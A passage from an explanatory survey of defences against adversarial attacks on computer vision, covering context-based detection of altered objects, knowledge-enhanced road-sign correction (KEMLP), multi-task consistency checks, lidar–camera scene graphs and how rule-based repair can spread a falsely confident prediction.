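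The tested attacks gave an object the wrong label, hid it or made a nonexistent one appear, using either digital noise or simulated stickers. Across two collections of photographs, the AUC ranged from 0.869 to 0.989, compared with 0.540 to 0.779 for an earlier method that ignored context.

They also tested 1,000 altered stop signs that the detector had misclassified. The table shows the share the system caught at different false alarm rates.

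| False alarms among unaltered regions | Visual features only | With context |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 54% |
| 1% | 64% | 74% |
| 10% | 91% | 93% |

Context helped most when few false alarms were acceptable. The table probably understates the value of context, because the visual features already contain some information about the surroundings. But the false alarm rate is per region, so if an image has 100 regions and the errors are independent, even a rate of 0.1% would produce at least one false alarm in nearly 10% of unaltered images.

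The attacks in this study altered only one object or background region per image, so the rest of the scene remained reliable evidence. Even then, the system sometimes flagged an unaltered object. In one image, the attack changed a horse's label, and the system flagged both the horse and the person next to it, though Li and colleagues say this was rare.

### Correcting the labels of road signs

A system can also use rules to correct a prediction that an attack has changed. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) adds detectors for shape, colour and content to a road sign classifier. The system, KEMLP, connects the detectors to the classifier through soft rules with learned weights and chooses the label with the highest total score.

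Suppose that agreeing with the main classifier is worth 2 points and satisfying each of these rules is worth 3:

- A stop sign is an octagon.
- A sign with the word "STOP" is a stop sign.

Stickers make the main classifier reject a real stop sign, but the other detectors find an octagon and the word "STOP". The label "stop sign" satisfies both rules and scores 6. The label "other sign" scores 5 because it agrees with the classifier and satisfies the octagon rule, which allows other signs to be octagons too. The system therefore chooses "stop sign" and corrects the mistake. It would not do so with the octagon rule alone, because both labels satisfy that rule.

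In a test with physically altered stop signs, KEMLP raised accuracy from 5% to 87.5%. All the accuracies in this test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that it included only about 40 signs. Against the strongest digital attack, KEMLP raised accuracy from 3.63% to only 26.13%. It slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered signs in the digital test, from 99.38% to 98.28%.

Gürel and colleagues also proved that more detectors can make the system more reliable. In a simplified case with n rules of each of the two kinds above, accuracy is at least

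1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

Here α is the chance that a detector gives its decisive signal when it should, and ε is the chance that it does so when it should not. With five rules of each kind, α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the system is right at least 97% of the time, even if the main classifier gets every attacked image wrong.

The proof assumes that the detectors make independent errors, but an attacker can try to make those errors correlated. Gürel and colleagues tested attacks based on an imitation of the whole system. But when the attacker had full knowledge of a network, the attack targeted only the main classifier.

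### Attackers who aim for agreement

Rules compare predictions only with one another, so a false scene passes every check if its parts are consistent. Reversing "left" in one direction breaks the inverse rule, so an attacker has to reverse it in both directions to pass. Stricter rules force the attacker to change more predictions, but this may not be much harder, because altering one object can affect many predictions at once, as the blurred edge did.

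Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much an attacker can gain by trying to make two networks agree. Both networks analyse the same driving images, but one draws boxes around objects and the other marks their outlines. Two detections match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of each network's share of matched detections. For example, if one network finds ten objects, the other finds eight and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

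For one pair of networks, the results were as follows. Accuracy is mean average precision.

| Target of the attack | Consistency score | Accuracy of boxes | Accuracy of outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 29.8% | 19.8% |
| Box network | 0.10 | 0.04% | 7.1% |
| Outline network | 0.06 | 18.2% | 0.01% |
| Both networks | 0.34 | 0.12% | 0.37% |
| Both networks, aiming for agreement | 0.52 | 1.2% | 2.7% |

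When the attack targeted one network, the best pairs detected it with an AUC of 0.999. An attack that aimed to make the networks agree was harder to detect, but the AUC was still 0.95, and the attack still left the networks almost useless. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit acknowledge that the attack could be improved. *GraphRectify* (2026) warns that attackers who take a detector into account can often bypass it, even if it seemed reliable against ordinary attacks.

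Comparing different sensors also makes attacks harder. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) studies attacks on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In a simulated scene, the attack changed a van's apparent distance but kept it aligned with the van in the camera image, so comparing the boxes from the two sensors did not reveal the attack. But the sensors' scene graphs showed different relations between the van and a truck. Hallyburton and Pajic note that each graph can be consistent on its own even when the two conflict. They present only case studies, without detection or false alarm rates. An attacker who controlled both sensors could also make the graphs match.

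An attacker may also tamper with the base model before anyone uses it. Chang, Chen and colleagues showed in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) that a scene graph network can contain a hidden trigger that changes relations involving one kind of object and leaves most other relations intact.

### How repair can spread a false prediction

Repair assumes that a high probability is good evidence, which makes it vulnerable to an attack that produces false confidence. Suppose an object stands to the right of a tower of four blocks. The base model correctly gives "right" a probability of 0.9 for three of the blocks. For the fourth, an attack has raised the probability of "left" to 0.9999. The rules require the object to be on the same side of all four blocks, so the solver compares:

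- left: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.0010
- right: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00007

It chooses "left" and changes the three correct relations to match the false one. This repair increases the errors among these four pairs from one to four and removes the rule violation that could have exposed the attack. The repair's cost is log(9³), about 6.6, compared with 0.08 for the two mugs, so a system that records costs might still detect the attack.

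Capping all probabilities at 0.99 would limit the influence of any one prediction. "Left" would then score about 0.0010 and "right" about 0.0073, so the solver would correct the attacked relation instead. But if the attacker alters two of the four relations, "left" again scores higher than "right" even with the cap, 0.0098 compared with 0.00008.
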